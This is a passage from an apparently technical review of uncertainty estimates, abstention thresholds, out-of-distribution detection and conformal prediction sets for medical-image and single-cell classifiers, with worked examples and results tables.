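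The uncertainty that BASILISC did show was sensibly concentrated on the most likely wrong label, the closest known relative of the omitted cell type. The median standard deviation was 0.057 when the researchers paired a cell of the omitted type with that relative, and 0.0015 when they paired it with any other type. The network's predictions therefore ruled out distant types with confidence but were less certain about the relative.

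When the researchers left out a whole family of related types, novelty detection improved to 0.73, but the network recognised only 49% of matching pairs from that family, compared with 82% when one type was missing. Adding 20 labelled cells of each missing type to the training data raised this to 93%, close to the 94% for known types. Labelling a few cells of a suspected new type may therefore help more than improving the uncertainty estimate.

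In a harder version of the task, the network had to find the other measurement of the same cell among thousands. An ensemble of ordinary networks succeeded for 6.2% of cells and the variational version for 4.8%, so estimating uncertainty this way reduced accuracy. Nearly nine in ten wrong matches were to a cell of the same type, which made them harmless for labelling. The variational version was slightly better at flagging matches to a different type, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.64 for a score that needed no repeated runs.

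These results suggest using separate scores to detect errors and novelty. Softmax confidence is a reasonable first choice for errors, and a distance between embeddings can detect some of the new types that softmax confidence misses.

### Early benchmarks in medical imaging

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included ones based on dropout, ensembles and distances between embeddings. None consistently beat softmax confidence at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

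Ensembles made predictions more accurate. On the retinal photographs, for example, an ensemble of three networks raised the AUROC for disease from 0.899 to 0.918. But ensembles were not consistently better at identifying which predictions were wrong. Most of the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the results are weak evidence of performance at a new hospital.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested DUQ, an earlier method that, like SNGP, gets uncertainty from distances in a single run. They had trouble training it on two datasets. Its accuracy on breast ultrasound was 0.561, compared with 0.740 for an ordinary network. They didn't test SNGP, which works differently and may not have this problem, but anyone using it should check that accuracy hasn't fallen.

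In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a wider comparison under many kinds of shift, mostly on ordinary photographs. Softmax confidence was again the best method overall. They also argued that researchers should judge the model and its confidence score together, because a method can look good at finding errors just by making the model produce extra errors that are easy to spot.

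Their preferred measure, AURC, ranks cases from most to least confident and averages the error rates among the cases above each possible cut-off, so lower is better. Suppose a model makes one error in four cases. If the error has the third-highest confidence, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four cases are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 15%. If the error has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 52%.

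Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, applied this measure to four biomedical tasks with realistic shifts. These are the AURCs, in percent, for plain softmax and for softmax averaged over dropout runs:

| Task | Test images | Softmax | Softmax with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Same sources | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Chest X-rays | New source | 23.1 | 22.1 |
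| Skin lesions | Same sources | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skin lesions | New hospital | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Skin lesions | New lesion subtypes | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | Same batches | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Cell microscopy | New batches | 32.4 | 31.8 |
| Lung nodules | Same types | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Lung nodules | New nodule types | 12.1 | 11.5 |

Dropout gave the best results overall, but its advantage was tiny compared with the effect of the shifts. For new skin lesion subtypes, the error rate averaged about 49% across confidence cut-offs, so confidence was almost useless for choosing which predictions to trust. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could reliably prevent silent failures.

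The best method could also differ between datasets with the same kind of shift. A method that learns a separate confidence score beat all the others when the new skin images came from one hospital, but did poorly when they came from another. On chest X-rays, dropout made the results worse for darkened images and better for brightened ones. A test at one outside hospital is therefore weak evidence of which uncertainty method will work best at another.

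### When referral failed on retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on American photographs and tested them on Indian ones. Each model referred the cases with the most uncertain predictions to a doctor and kept the rest. As a model referred more cases, its results on the ones it kept should have improved.

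Referring uncertain cases improved results on the American photographs, where an ordinary network's AUROC was 0.87 with no referrals and averaged 0.91 over all referral rates. On the Indian photographs, its AUROC fell from 0.94 with no referrals to 0.91 when it referred half the cases and 0.82 when it referred 70%, so it was worst at ranking the cases it was most confident about.

Monte Carlo dropout had the same problem. Its AUROC was 0.96 with no referrals but averaged 0.86 over all referral rates. Srivastava and colleagues used the total uncertainty here, so including the epistemic part did not fix the problem. They also pretrained a network on unlabelled photographs from both countries, which gave an AUROC of 0.95 without referrals but an average of only 0.82. The pretraining had separated the two countries' photographs more clearly than it separated sick patients from healthy ones.

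The cause was a group of healthy Indian patients whom the model confidently diagnosed with retinopathy. The model was more confident in some of these wrong diagnoses than in any of its correct "healthy" predictions. Referral removed the uncertain cases but not these patients, so they made up a growing share of the healthy patients who remained.

The fall in AUROC makes the failure look worse than the accuracy figures do. The ordinary network's accuracy was 0.86 with no referrals and averaged 0.90 over all referral rates, so referral still improved accuracy a little. The two measures can differ sharply when few healthy patients remain after referral. Suppose 90 sick patients and 10 healthy ones remain. All the sick patients have high scores, and three of the healthy ones have scores spread evenly among those of the sick. The model's accuracy is 97%, but its AUROC is only 0.85. A hospital should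 check both measures, and count false positives and missed cases separately.

### Uncertainty for individual pixels

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) found an uncertainty estimate that held up better under shift, although on a different kind of task. The study trained a network to mark which pixels in a retinal photograph belong to blood vessels, then compared Monte Carlo dropout with test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation here ran the network on the original image, two mirror images and three rotations. It then reversed each change and measured how much the predictions for each pixel varied.

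In retinal vessel segmentation, test-time augmentation identified wrong pixels with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for 30 dropout runs, and was about three times as fast. When Maganti set the threshold separately for each image, sending the most uncertain 25% of pixels for review removed around 80% of the errors. On two other retinal datasets, the AUROC for identifying wrong pixels stayed above 0.83, even though the overlap between predicted and true vessels fell by 6.5 percentage points.

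The comparison may be unfair to dropout, which might have done better in more layers. Maganti used it only near the end of the network, and Saran and colleagues found that dropout in a single layer can give scores close to zero.

The good results on new datasets may also depend on the task. Errors in marking vessels often occur at edges and on thin branches, which are hard to mark in any photograph, so the model is likely to be uncertain there whichever camera was used. When a model confidently diagnoses retinopathy in a healthy eye, the error isn't tied to a visible edge in this way. Mirroring or rotating the photograph also leaves its colours unchanged, so if an unfamiliar camera's colours caused the error, the model could give the same wrong answer for all six copies.

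## Setting the threshold for refusing to answer

An uncertainty estimate or an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each case a score, but someone has to choose the score at which the model abstains and passes the case to a person. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but takes up more of experts' time, so the right value depends on how harmful the errors are and how valuable that time is.

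### Chow's rule

Suppose an expert review costs $c_r$ and a wrong answer costs $c_e$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average. Abstaining costs $c_r$ whatever the value of $p$, so it is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1-p > \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

Under Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, a model should abstain when its probability of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, the model should abstain when its probability of error is above 0.1, meaning its confidence is below 0.9. Answering costs 0.5 on average at a confidence of 0.95, which is less than a review, and 2 at a confidence of 0.8, which is more.

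The rule assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 3% of cases wrong, the expected loss from a review is $1 + 0.03 \times 10 = 1.3$, and the threshold falls to 0.87.

A single threshold is also too simple when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 50 for missing a disease, 5 for a false diagnosis and still 1 for a review. The model should answer "healthy" only if the probability of disease is below 1/50, or 0.02. It should answer "sick" only if the probability of being healthy is below 1/5, which means the probability of disease is above 0.8. Patients whose probability of disease is between 0.02 and 0.8 go to review.

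The rule depends on $p$ being the true probability. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 on target data but is right only 70% of the time. Under the rule, the user would accept these answers, with an expected loss of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ per case, compared with 1 for a review. Cell types missing from the model's labels cause the same problem. Suppose a model is right for 95% of the known cells that get a confidence of 0.95, but one in ten cells at that confidence belongs to a type it has no label for. Its accuracy at that confidence is then $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$, so those cells should go to review.

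The direct remedy is to label some target cases and find the confidence at which accuracy falls below 90%. This takes many labels, because only the cases near the threshold are informative. If the model is right on 18 of 20 labelled cases with confidence close to the proposed threshold, its accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

### The curve of error against answer rate

With labelled cases, a user can also see what every possible threshold would do. The method is to sort the cases by confidence, answer only those above a threshold, and record the answer rate and the error rate among the answered cases. Moving the threshold from high to low traces a curve. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, using the same costs of 1 and 10:

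| Lowest confidence answered | Answer rate | Errors | Error rate of answered cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 550 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 13 | 1.9% | 430 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 21 | 2.6% | 410 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 41 | 4.6% | 510 |
| None | 100% | 81 | 8.1% | 810 |

The right end of the curve shows the model's error rate when it answers every case, 8.1%. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the curve would be flat at that height. A perfect confidence score would rank all 81 errors last, so the error rate would stay at zero up to an answer rate of 91.9%. The AURC from the medical imaging benchmarks is the average height of this curve.

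Chow's rule applies to the cases next to the threshold, which are always less accurate than the average answered case if the score works at all. Choosing a threshold from the average error rate can therefore set it too low. On this curve, a threshold of 0.70 gives an average error rate of 4.6%, which would satisfy someone who wanted fewer than 5% errors. But lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 adds 100 answers and 20 errors. One error here counts as much as 10 reviews, so the 20 errors outweigh the 100 reviews avoided.

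An accuracy score means little without the share of cases the model answered. *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Abdelaal, Michielsen and colleagues, 2019) tested 22 cell annotation methods on 27 datasets and left refused cells out of the F1 score. One of the best methods was a support vector machine, which separates cell types with flat boundaries. The study also tested a version of it that refuses cells whose top probability is below 0.7. When trained on 1% of a mouse atlas, this version had a median F1 of 0.993, almost the same as the 0.994 it reached with all the training data, but it refused 28.9% of cells instead of 1.3%.

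A program can therefore improve its score just by refusing hard cells. *CaliMem* (2026), which reuses one of Abdelaal and colleagues' tests and the same threshold of 0.7, guards against this by counting a result as a failure if fewer than half of the known cells get a known label.

### False alarms when unfamiliar samples are rare

OOD detectors also need a threshold, which is harder to choose because OOD samples are rare. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 samples, of which 2% are OOD. Its detector flags 5% of familiar samples and 35% of OOD ones, as the variational network did in the test on viral sequences.

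| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| OOD | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Only 70 of the 560 flags, or one in eight, are correct. The detector also misses 130 OOD samples, so OOD samples make up 1.4% of those the model answers, not much less than the original 2%.

Moving the threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other. The next table assumes that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and OOD samples, which gives it an AUROC of 0.81.

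| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False flags | True flags | Missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 98 | 28 | 172 | 22% |
| 5% | 35% | 490 | 70 | 130 | 13% |
| 10% | 49% | 980 | 98 | 102 | 9% |
| 20% | 66% | 1,960 | 132 | 68 | 6% |

The same comparison determines which row to choose. Going from a 5% to a 10% false-alarm rate adds 518 reviews and catches 28 more OOD samples. If missing a sample is as bad as doing 10 extra reviews, catching those 28 is worth only 280 reviews, so the change isn't worthwhile. If missing a sample is as bad as doing 100 extra reviews, catching them is worth 2,800, and even the 20% row is better than the 10% row.

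These numbers also depend on the share of samples that are OOD, which a user rarely knows in advance. If 20% of the 10,000 samples were OOD, the 5% threshold would produce 400 false flags and 700 true ones, so most flags would be right.

A false-alarm rate measured on source data may also not hold on target data. If a new scanner raised the score of every familiar sample by half a standard deviation, a threshold meant to flag 5% of them would flag 12.6%, or about 1,240 samples. A sudden rise in flags is therefore a reason to look at some of the flagged samples before concluding that the target data contain something new.

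### Preset thresholds in cell annotation

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to fix it in advance, as Abdelaal and colleagues did with 0.7. They did not use the unseen cells to set it, so their tests show what a user with an unknown dataset could expect from the programs available in 2019.

The programs first received cells from a tissue absent from the training data, so the right result was to refuse every cell. Two programs, scPred and scmapcluster, refused close to 100% of the cells in all four tests. The SVM with refusal and scmapcell did well in most of the tests but failed when trained on mouse pancreas and tested on mouse brain. They labelled every brain cell they didn't refuse as a beta cell, the pancreatic cell that makes insulin.

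Abdelaal and colleagues next removed all T cells from the training data in one test and only memory T cells, a subtype, in another. For almost all the programs, T cells were harder to refuse than memory T cells. The researchers had expected the opposite, because T cells differ clearly from the other blood cells in the data, whereas several subtypes similar to memory T cells were still in the training data. With all T cells removed from training, the SVM labelled nearly every T cell as a B cell.

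This happens because a probability threshold refuses cells that two known types fit equally well, not cells that no known type fits. Suppose a CD4 T cell scores 5 for each of two CD8 T cell types and 2 for B cells. Softmax gives each CD8 type a probability of 0.49, which is below 0.7, so the program refuses the cell. If one of the CD8 types is missing from the training data, the other gets 0.95 and the program accepts the cell. In the real data, the SVM refused 75.57% of CD4 T cells when the training data included two CD8 types, but only 10.53% of the same cells when it included one.

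Programs still use preset thresholds. In its only test on a cell type missing from the training data, *SpikGPT* refused to label 97% of the alpha cells at its stricter threshold of 0.95, and it labeled most of the other 3% as a closely related type of pancreatic cell. But for any given model, a threshold of 0.95 refuses at least as many cells of known types as a threshold of 0.7.

### Thresholds based on known cases

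Another method is to decide what share of known cases the model may refuse and set the threshold accordingly. This requires no examples of unknown cases. Conformal methods also work this way and add a formal guarantee.

In *Hierarchical progressive learning of cell identities in single-cell data*, Michielsen, Reinders and Mahfouz (2021) used two steps to decide which cells to refuse to label. In the first, they ran a principal component analysis on the source cells, rebuilt each new cell from the main components, and measured the error. They set the threshold so that about 1% of known cells would exceed it. Suppose two genes always have equal values in the source data, so the main component is the line where they are equal. A cell with values of 3 and 1 gets rebuilt as 2 and 2, which leaves an error. A cell with values of 10 and 10 lies on the line and gets rebuilt perfectly, however extreme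 it is, so the method needs a second step.

For that step they compared the ordinary linear SVM with a one-class SVM, which draws a tight boundary around each known type instead of a boundary between types. On simulated data with one type removed, the one-class version refused all cells of that type and the linear version refused 38.9%. On mouse brain data, the one-class version was better at refusing cells when a narrow subtype was missing, while the linear version was better when a whole branch of related types was missing.

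The one-class version, with its tight boundary, also refused more known cells. On the simulated data with no cell type missing, it gave 92.9% of cells the correct specific label, while the linear version refused only 0.9% of cells and labeled almost all the rest correctly.

The most recent test of this kind used recordings of brain activity (EEG) instead of gene expression. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) trained a model on common types of epileptic seizure and tested it on four rare ones. They divided the recordings into 15-second windows and set each threshold to refuse 5% of the windows with known seizure types from a separate group of patients.

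The best of the seven scores, Mahalanobis distance, detected the rare types with an AUROC of 0.66. With a threshold that wrongly accepted at most 10% of the rare windows, the model could correctly label only 26% of the known ones. A threshold that kept 95% of the model's usual accuracy on known seizures accepted 76% of the rare windows. The classifier was only 55% to 74% accurate on known types, which limits what any threshold can achieve.

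Even this modest AUROC may overstate how well the scores detect unfamiliar seizures. Every patient with a rare seizure type was new to the model, so the scores may have partly detected unfamiliar patients. When the researchers held out a common type, generalized non-specific seizures, the energy score detected it with an AUROC of 0.60 in new patients and 0.51 in patients whose other seizures had been in the training data.

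### Thresholds based on the target data

A threshold can instead adapt to each new dataset. Xiong, Wang and colleagues did this with a program called mtANN in *Cell-type annotation with accurate unseen cell-type identification using multiple references* (2023). The program trains many networks on several labelled datasets and combines three measures of uncertainty: the average entropy of the networks' predictions, the entropy of their averaged prediction, and how often their labels disagree. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to the uncertainty scores of all the target cells and declines to label those with high scores. Cells of the unseen type influence this threshold, but the program doesn't use their labels, so a user could set a threshold the same way.

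In 75 tests of mtANN on blood and pancreas cells, researchers removed one cell type at a time from the training data. In one example, the missing B cells made up 11% of the target cells, and mtANN refused to label close to 11%. Seurat, a widely used program, always refuses 20%. When the missing type was the much rarer dendritic cell, mtANN refused fewer cells, while Seurat and two programs with fixed thresholds refused far too many.

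The weakness of this approach is its assumption that uncertain cells belong to an unseen type. In a dataset with no new types but many damaged cells, the damaged cells could form the group with high scores.

*CeLLTra*, from December 2025, uses a cruder threshold, the median score in the test set, which includes the unseen cell types. If the program applies this threshold to all cells together, it flags half of them in any dataset. If unseen types made up a tenth of the cells, at least four in five flags would be wrong.

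Some common performance measures depend on a threshold that no user could set, because finding it requires knowing which cells are unfamiliar. In a 2025 evaluation of six detectors, Theunissen and colleagues removed the 22, 34 or 42 rarest of 60 lung cell types from the training data, and also tested new patients, tissues and protocols. They concluded that detectors can accurately identify new cell types. Besides AUROC, they reported how many familiar cells a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Xiong and colleagues likewise ran one comparison in which every program rejected a share of cells equal to the true share of unseen ones. These figures are fair for ranking detectors, but a user who sets a threshold on known cells should expect a different detection rate.

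### Answering "T cell" when the subtype is unclear

Refusing to label a cell at all discards any information the model has about its broader type. Hierarchical abstention uses a tree of cell types, in which memory CD4 T cells are a subtype of CD4 T cells, which are a subtype of T cells. The model gives a broader label when its confidence in the subtype is low.

Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option*, describe an algorithm that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

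1. Take the most probable specific type.
2. If its probability reaches the threshold, give that label.
3. If not, move up to the parent type, whose probability is the sum of its children's probabilities.
4. Repeat until a label reaches the threshold. Reaching the top of the tree means refusing the cell.

Suppose a model assigns a cell probabilities of 0.45 for memory CD4 T cell, 0.35 for naive CD4 T cell, 0.12 for CD8 T cell, 0.05 for B cell and 0.03 for monocyte. B and T cells are lymphocytes, but monocytes aren't.

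| Threshold | Ordinary abstention | Hierarchical abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Memory CD4 T cell | Memory CD4 T cell |
| 0.75 | Unknown | CD4 T cell (0.80) |
| 0.90 | Unknown | T cell (0.92) |
| 0.95 | Unknown | Lymphocyte (0.97) |

A different version starts at the top. It needs a separate classifier at each branching point, and the probability of a label is the product of the probabilities along the path to it:

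$$P(v \mid x) = \prod_{v' \in \text{path}(v)} P(v' \mid \text{parent}(v'), x).$$

For the same cell, the model might assign probabilities of 0.97 to lymphocyte, 0.95 to T cell among lymphocytes, and 0.87 to CD4 among T cells. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.80 for "CD4 T cell". The program follows the most probable branch and stops before the product falls below the threshold.

The two versions can disagree. Suppose the probability of B cell is 0.48, and four T cell subtypes have 0.13 each, or 0.52 together. With a threshold of 0.5, the version that starts at the bottom begins with B cell, the most probable specific type, and moves up to "lymphocyte" because 0.48 is below the threshold. The version that starts at the top gives the more useful answer, "T cell".

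Theunissen and colleagues tested both versions with three kinds of classifier on five datasets from mouse brain, human samples and fruit flies. At the same threshold, hierarchical abstention left far fewer cells without any label than ordinary abstention. The versions that started at the top also tended to keep more specific labels.

The study counts a broad label as correct if the cell belongs to that broad type. This is reasonable, but it means that accuracy rises partly because broad labels are easier to get right. A program that labelled every blood cell "blood cell" would always be correct. Comparisons of thresholds should therefore also include how many cells get each level of label. The label "T cell" is specific enough for counting T cells, but not for studying their subtypes.

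The same threshold had very different effects on different classifiers. Logistic regression refused few cells until the threshold was high, while random forests and SVMs refused cells more gradually, so a threshold chosen for one is of little use for another. Logistic regression may also have been overconfident. Theunissen and colleagues argue that it wasn't, because its accuracy was 80% to 90% at every threshold, but its average confidence could have been higher than its accuracy. They recommend plotting accuracy and refusals against the threshold for every new use, which would reveal any overconfidence.

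The tree also has to match the gene expression. Classifiers built around a tree did worse on the two fly datasets, whose trees came from an anatomical vocabulary, possibly because types with similar gene expression were far apart in the tree.

Hierarchical abstention helps only when the model is unsure between related types. It doesn't solve the problem of missing types, and Theunissen and colleagues did not test it for that purpose. If a model gives an alpha cell a 0.99 probability of being a beta cell, the algorithm stops at the first step.

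Some programs use the tree to name cell types that are missing from the training data. *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types* introduced OnClass, which places cells and the 2,331 cell types in a standard vocabulary in the same space, so that a cell can get the label of a nearby type even if the training data had no examples of it. In one mouse dataset, OnClass correctly named 97% of cells when 8 types were missing, but 54% when 21 were. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Guo and Henao, 2026) reported a harder test, with 99 unseen types in 212 new datasets. Its model's accuracy averaged 28.6% per type, higher than that of any other model tested. At that accuracy, a name is only a suggestion for the person who reviews the cell.

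### When refusals fall unevenly on groups

A common objection to abstention is that it can help patients on average while making things worse for a minority. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this can happen, and that it is easy to miss because average accuracy usually improves. Suppose a model has these results for two groups of patients, with a threshold of 0.9:

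| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy with no refusals | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Answer rate | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 98.6% | 66.7% | 96.2% |

Overall accuracy rises by 8 points, but group B has more refusals and lower accuracy on the answers it gets. This is because 20 of the model's 30 errors in group B have a confidence above 0.9, compared with 10 of its 90 errors in group A, so a single threshold removes most of group A's errors but few of group B's.

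Refusal rates can also vary greatly between patients. In the seizure study, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues calculated the share of each patient's windows that the model refused when it had not learned the seizure type. It should have refused all of them. They measured the spread between patients with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If four patients have a refusal rate of zero and a fifth has 50%, the mean is 10%, the standard deviation is 20% and the coefficient is 2. In the study, the coefficients for the two scores compared were between 0.7 and 1.8. The model refused almost nothing for most patients and refused often for a few. The GHOST score was designed to treat classes more evenly, but it was not significantly fairer to patients than the energy score. Some comparisons included as few as eight patients, so they could have missed a real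 difference.

One approach is to make the model equally accurate for each group before adding abstention. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that abstention can still work well for such models. They are hard to train, however, especially when the group of each training example is unknown.

Another option is to apply Chow's rule to each group separately, using labelled cases from that group. In the example, answering group B's confident cases carries an average loss of 3.3 per case, compared with 1 for a review, so the model should not answer for group B at all. This prevents the errors, but group B gets no benefit from the model and its patients may wait longer. Whether this is unfair depends on the quality and speed of the review. A hospital can at least publish each group's answer rate and error rate, since the overall average doesn't show them.

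### When the refused cases are the ones that matter

A strict threshold can also remove the cases that a study was meant to find. Researchers usually treat cells with uncertain labels as technical faults and filter them out, but in an experiment that alters genes or exposes tumour cells to a drug, the cells that fit no normal type may be the ones that responded. This problem motivated *AnnQ*, a method from 2026. *An overview of computational methods in single-cell transcriptomic cell type annotation* similarly notes that an unseen cell type in a tumour may affect how the disease progresses or responds to treatment.

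Cells of a rare type are more likely to be mislabeled or refused, even when the model has learned that type. Suppose a cell belongs to a type that makes up 0.1% of the source cells, and its gene expression is 100 times as likely under that type as under the common alternative. The rare type then gets a probability of 0.09 and the common type gets 0.91, which passes a threshold of 0.9, so the program gives the wrong label. If the expression is 1,000 times as likely under the rare type, each type gets about 0.5 and the program refuses the cell. The ratio has to be about 9,000 for the program to give the right label, compared with 9 for a type that makes up half of the cells.

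Small training sets add to the problem. In the mouse brain data, Michielsen and colleagues had only 11 examples of one type of astrocyte, a support cell. The one-class SVM never labelled this type correctly, although it should have been easy to recognise because all the other types were neurons.

Chow's rule can give different types of error different weights. This is more precise than lowering the threshold for everything, which would let in many ordinary errors. If overlooking a rare tumour cell is weighted 200 times as heavily as a review, then any cell with more than a 0.5% chance of being one should go to review, even when another label has a probability of 0.99.

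In research, the simplest approach is to keep the refused cells and analyse them as a group. Poor measurements are a likely explanation if the cells are scattered among many known types, but cells that cluster together and share marker genes may be a new type. The alpha cells that *SpikGPT* refused formed a distinct cluster of this kind. *AnnQ* applies the idea by scoring how each cell's pattern of uncertainty compares with that of a normal population. In data from genetic and drug-resistance experiments, it detected abnormal cell states that ordinary clustering had not separated.

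This only helps with cells that the program refused. Christidis and colleagues simulated a dataset containing a cell type that was missing from the source data, and the annotation program labelled those cells as one of two known types. Their separate anomaly check still identified them as a distinct population. Running such a check on accepted as well as refused cells can therefore recover rare cells that passed a confidence threshold with the wrong label.

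## Prediction sets with a stated error rate, and how shift breaks the guarantee

In conformal prediction, the user states an acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, and the method gives each case a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With an ordinary confidence threshold, the user instead picks the cut-off first and then measures how many errors get through. The conformal guarantee holds for any model, accurate or not, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the labelled cases used to set its threshold. A new hospital or laboratory usually breaks that condition.

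### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction, a widely used version, needs only a classifier that outputs probabilities. Corbetta, Finos and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints*, give the steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that the model did not train on, called the calibration set. Give each one the score $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}$, where $p_{y_i}$ is the model's probability for the true label. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
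2. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.
3. For a new case, put every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$ into the set.

Suppose a model classifies pancreatic cells as beta, delta or ductal. There are 19 calibration cells, and their three highest scores are 0.47, 0.62 and 0.81. For a 90% target, $k = 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the threshold is 0.62 and a label needs a probability of at least 0.38. For a 95% target, $k = 19$, the threshold is 0.81, and a probability of 0.19 is enough. Four new cells would get these sets:

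| Beta | Delta | Ductal | Set at 90% | Set at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Beta | Beta |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Beta | Beta, delta |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Beta, delta | Beta, delta |
| 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Empty | All three |

A set with one label serves as an answer. An empty set, or one with several labels, amounts to an abstention.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to come in any order. This holds for random draws from one population but usually fails for patients from two different hospitals.

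Imagine giving the new case a score as well, using its true label, which nobody knows yet. There are now $n+1$ scores. If every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. The set misses the true label only if the new score is above the threshold, which means that it ranks higher than $k$. Leaving ties aside,

$$P(\text{set contains the true label}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

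Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the true label. With 19 calibration cells, it is 18/20 for the 90% target and 19/20 for the 95% target, and ties can only raise it.

Nineteen is also the minimum number of calibration cases for a 95% target. With 18, a new case has a 5.3% chance of scoring higher than all of them, which exceeds the 5% allowed. Even the highest calibration score is therefore too low a threshold, and the prediction set must include every label to keep the guarantee. A 90% target needs at least nine cases.

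### What the guarantee leaves open

The stated error rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases, so the error rate with any one calibration set can be higher. With 19 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, about one calibration set in twenty gives a true coverage below 77%. Corbetta and colleagues suggest using 1,000 cases for this target, which keeps coverage between 88% and 92% for about 96% of calibration sets.

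The guarantee is also an average over patients and hospitals. If coverage is 99% at four hospitals and 79% at a fifth, all the same size, the average is 95%, but a patient at the fifth hospital has a 21% risk of a miss, about four times the stated 5%.

Coverage can be even lower for rare classes. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) used a pancreas slide on which endocrine cells and T cells together made up 5.7% of all cells. Every prediction set for these two types could omit the true type and overall coverage would still be 90%, as long as coverage for the other types was 95.5%.

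The researchers divided the same slide into 206 regions of about 500 cells, calibrated on ten regions chosen at random, and applied the threshold to the rest. Over 200 repetitions, the error rates varied widely around the stated 10%. Cells within a region resemble one another, as cells from one donor do, so about 5,000 calibration cells from ten regions provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent cells.

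Finally, the error rate among the answers can be higher than $\alpha$, because sets with several labels rarely miss and so lower the average. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested a prostate cancer model on 179 biopsies of unusual tissue. The model alone made 44 errors, while the conformal version made 3 (2%) and flagged 143 biopsies for review. The error rate among the remaining 36 answers could therefore be as high as 8%.

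### Coverage of 0.85 instead of 0.95

Olsson and colleagues also showed the guarantee failing on biopsies from a scanner that the model had not trained on, where the sets missed more often than the stated rate at every level. A statistical test could detect the new scanner from 49 biopsies, and a new laboratory and scanner together from 10 or 12. Anyone with a few labelled target cases can run a check based on the proof. The scores of those cases should fall evenly among the ranks of the calibration scores, and a cluster at the top means that exchangeability has failed.

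Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, measured such a failure for pancreatic cancer. Their model uses gene activity to classify tumours as classical or basal-like, two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. They trained it on 140 tumours from the CPTAC research collection and tested it on 150 from The Cancer Genome Atlas. It ranked the new tumours well, with an AUROC of 0.938.

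Its prediction sets did much worse. With a target of 0.95, three of four conformal methods had a coverage of about 0.85, three times the stated error rate, and the fourth had 0.78. Yasar and colleagues then changed the calibration data. The table gives coverage for the version with a separate threshold for each subtype, with the share of abstentions in brackets:

| Calibration data | Target 0.95 | Target 0.90 | Target 0.80 |
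|---|---|---|---|
| 21 source tumours | 0.847 (1%) | 0.847 (1%) | 0.847 (1%) |
| 70 source tumours | 0.933 (20%) | 0.820 (8%) | 0.767 (17%) |
| A few dozen target tumours | 0.984 (61%) | 0.973 (50%) | 0.893 (7%) |

In the first row, changing the stated error rate made no difference. Nearly every tumour got a single label at every rate, so coverage was the same as the model's accuracy.

Yasar and colleagues blame the shift between cohorts, because target data restored coverage and more source data did not reliably do so. The shift probably explains only part of the gap. One subtype had just nine tumours in the first calibration set, and a 95% threshold for a single class needs 19. With nine, even using the highest score as the threshold guarantees only 90% coverage. With 70 calibration tumours, the coverage of 0.933 is within chance variation of the target. The 0.820 at the next target is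 harder to attribute to chance, although a calibration set of that size could still explain some of the shortfall.

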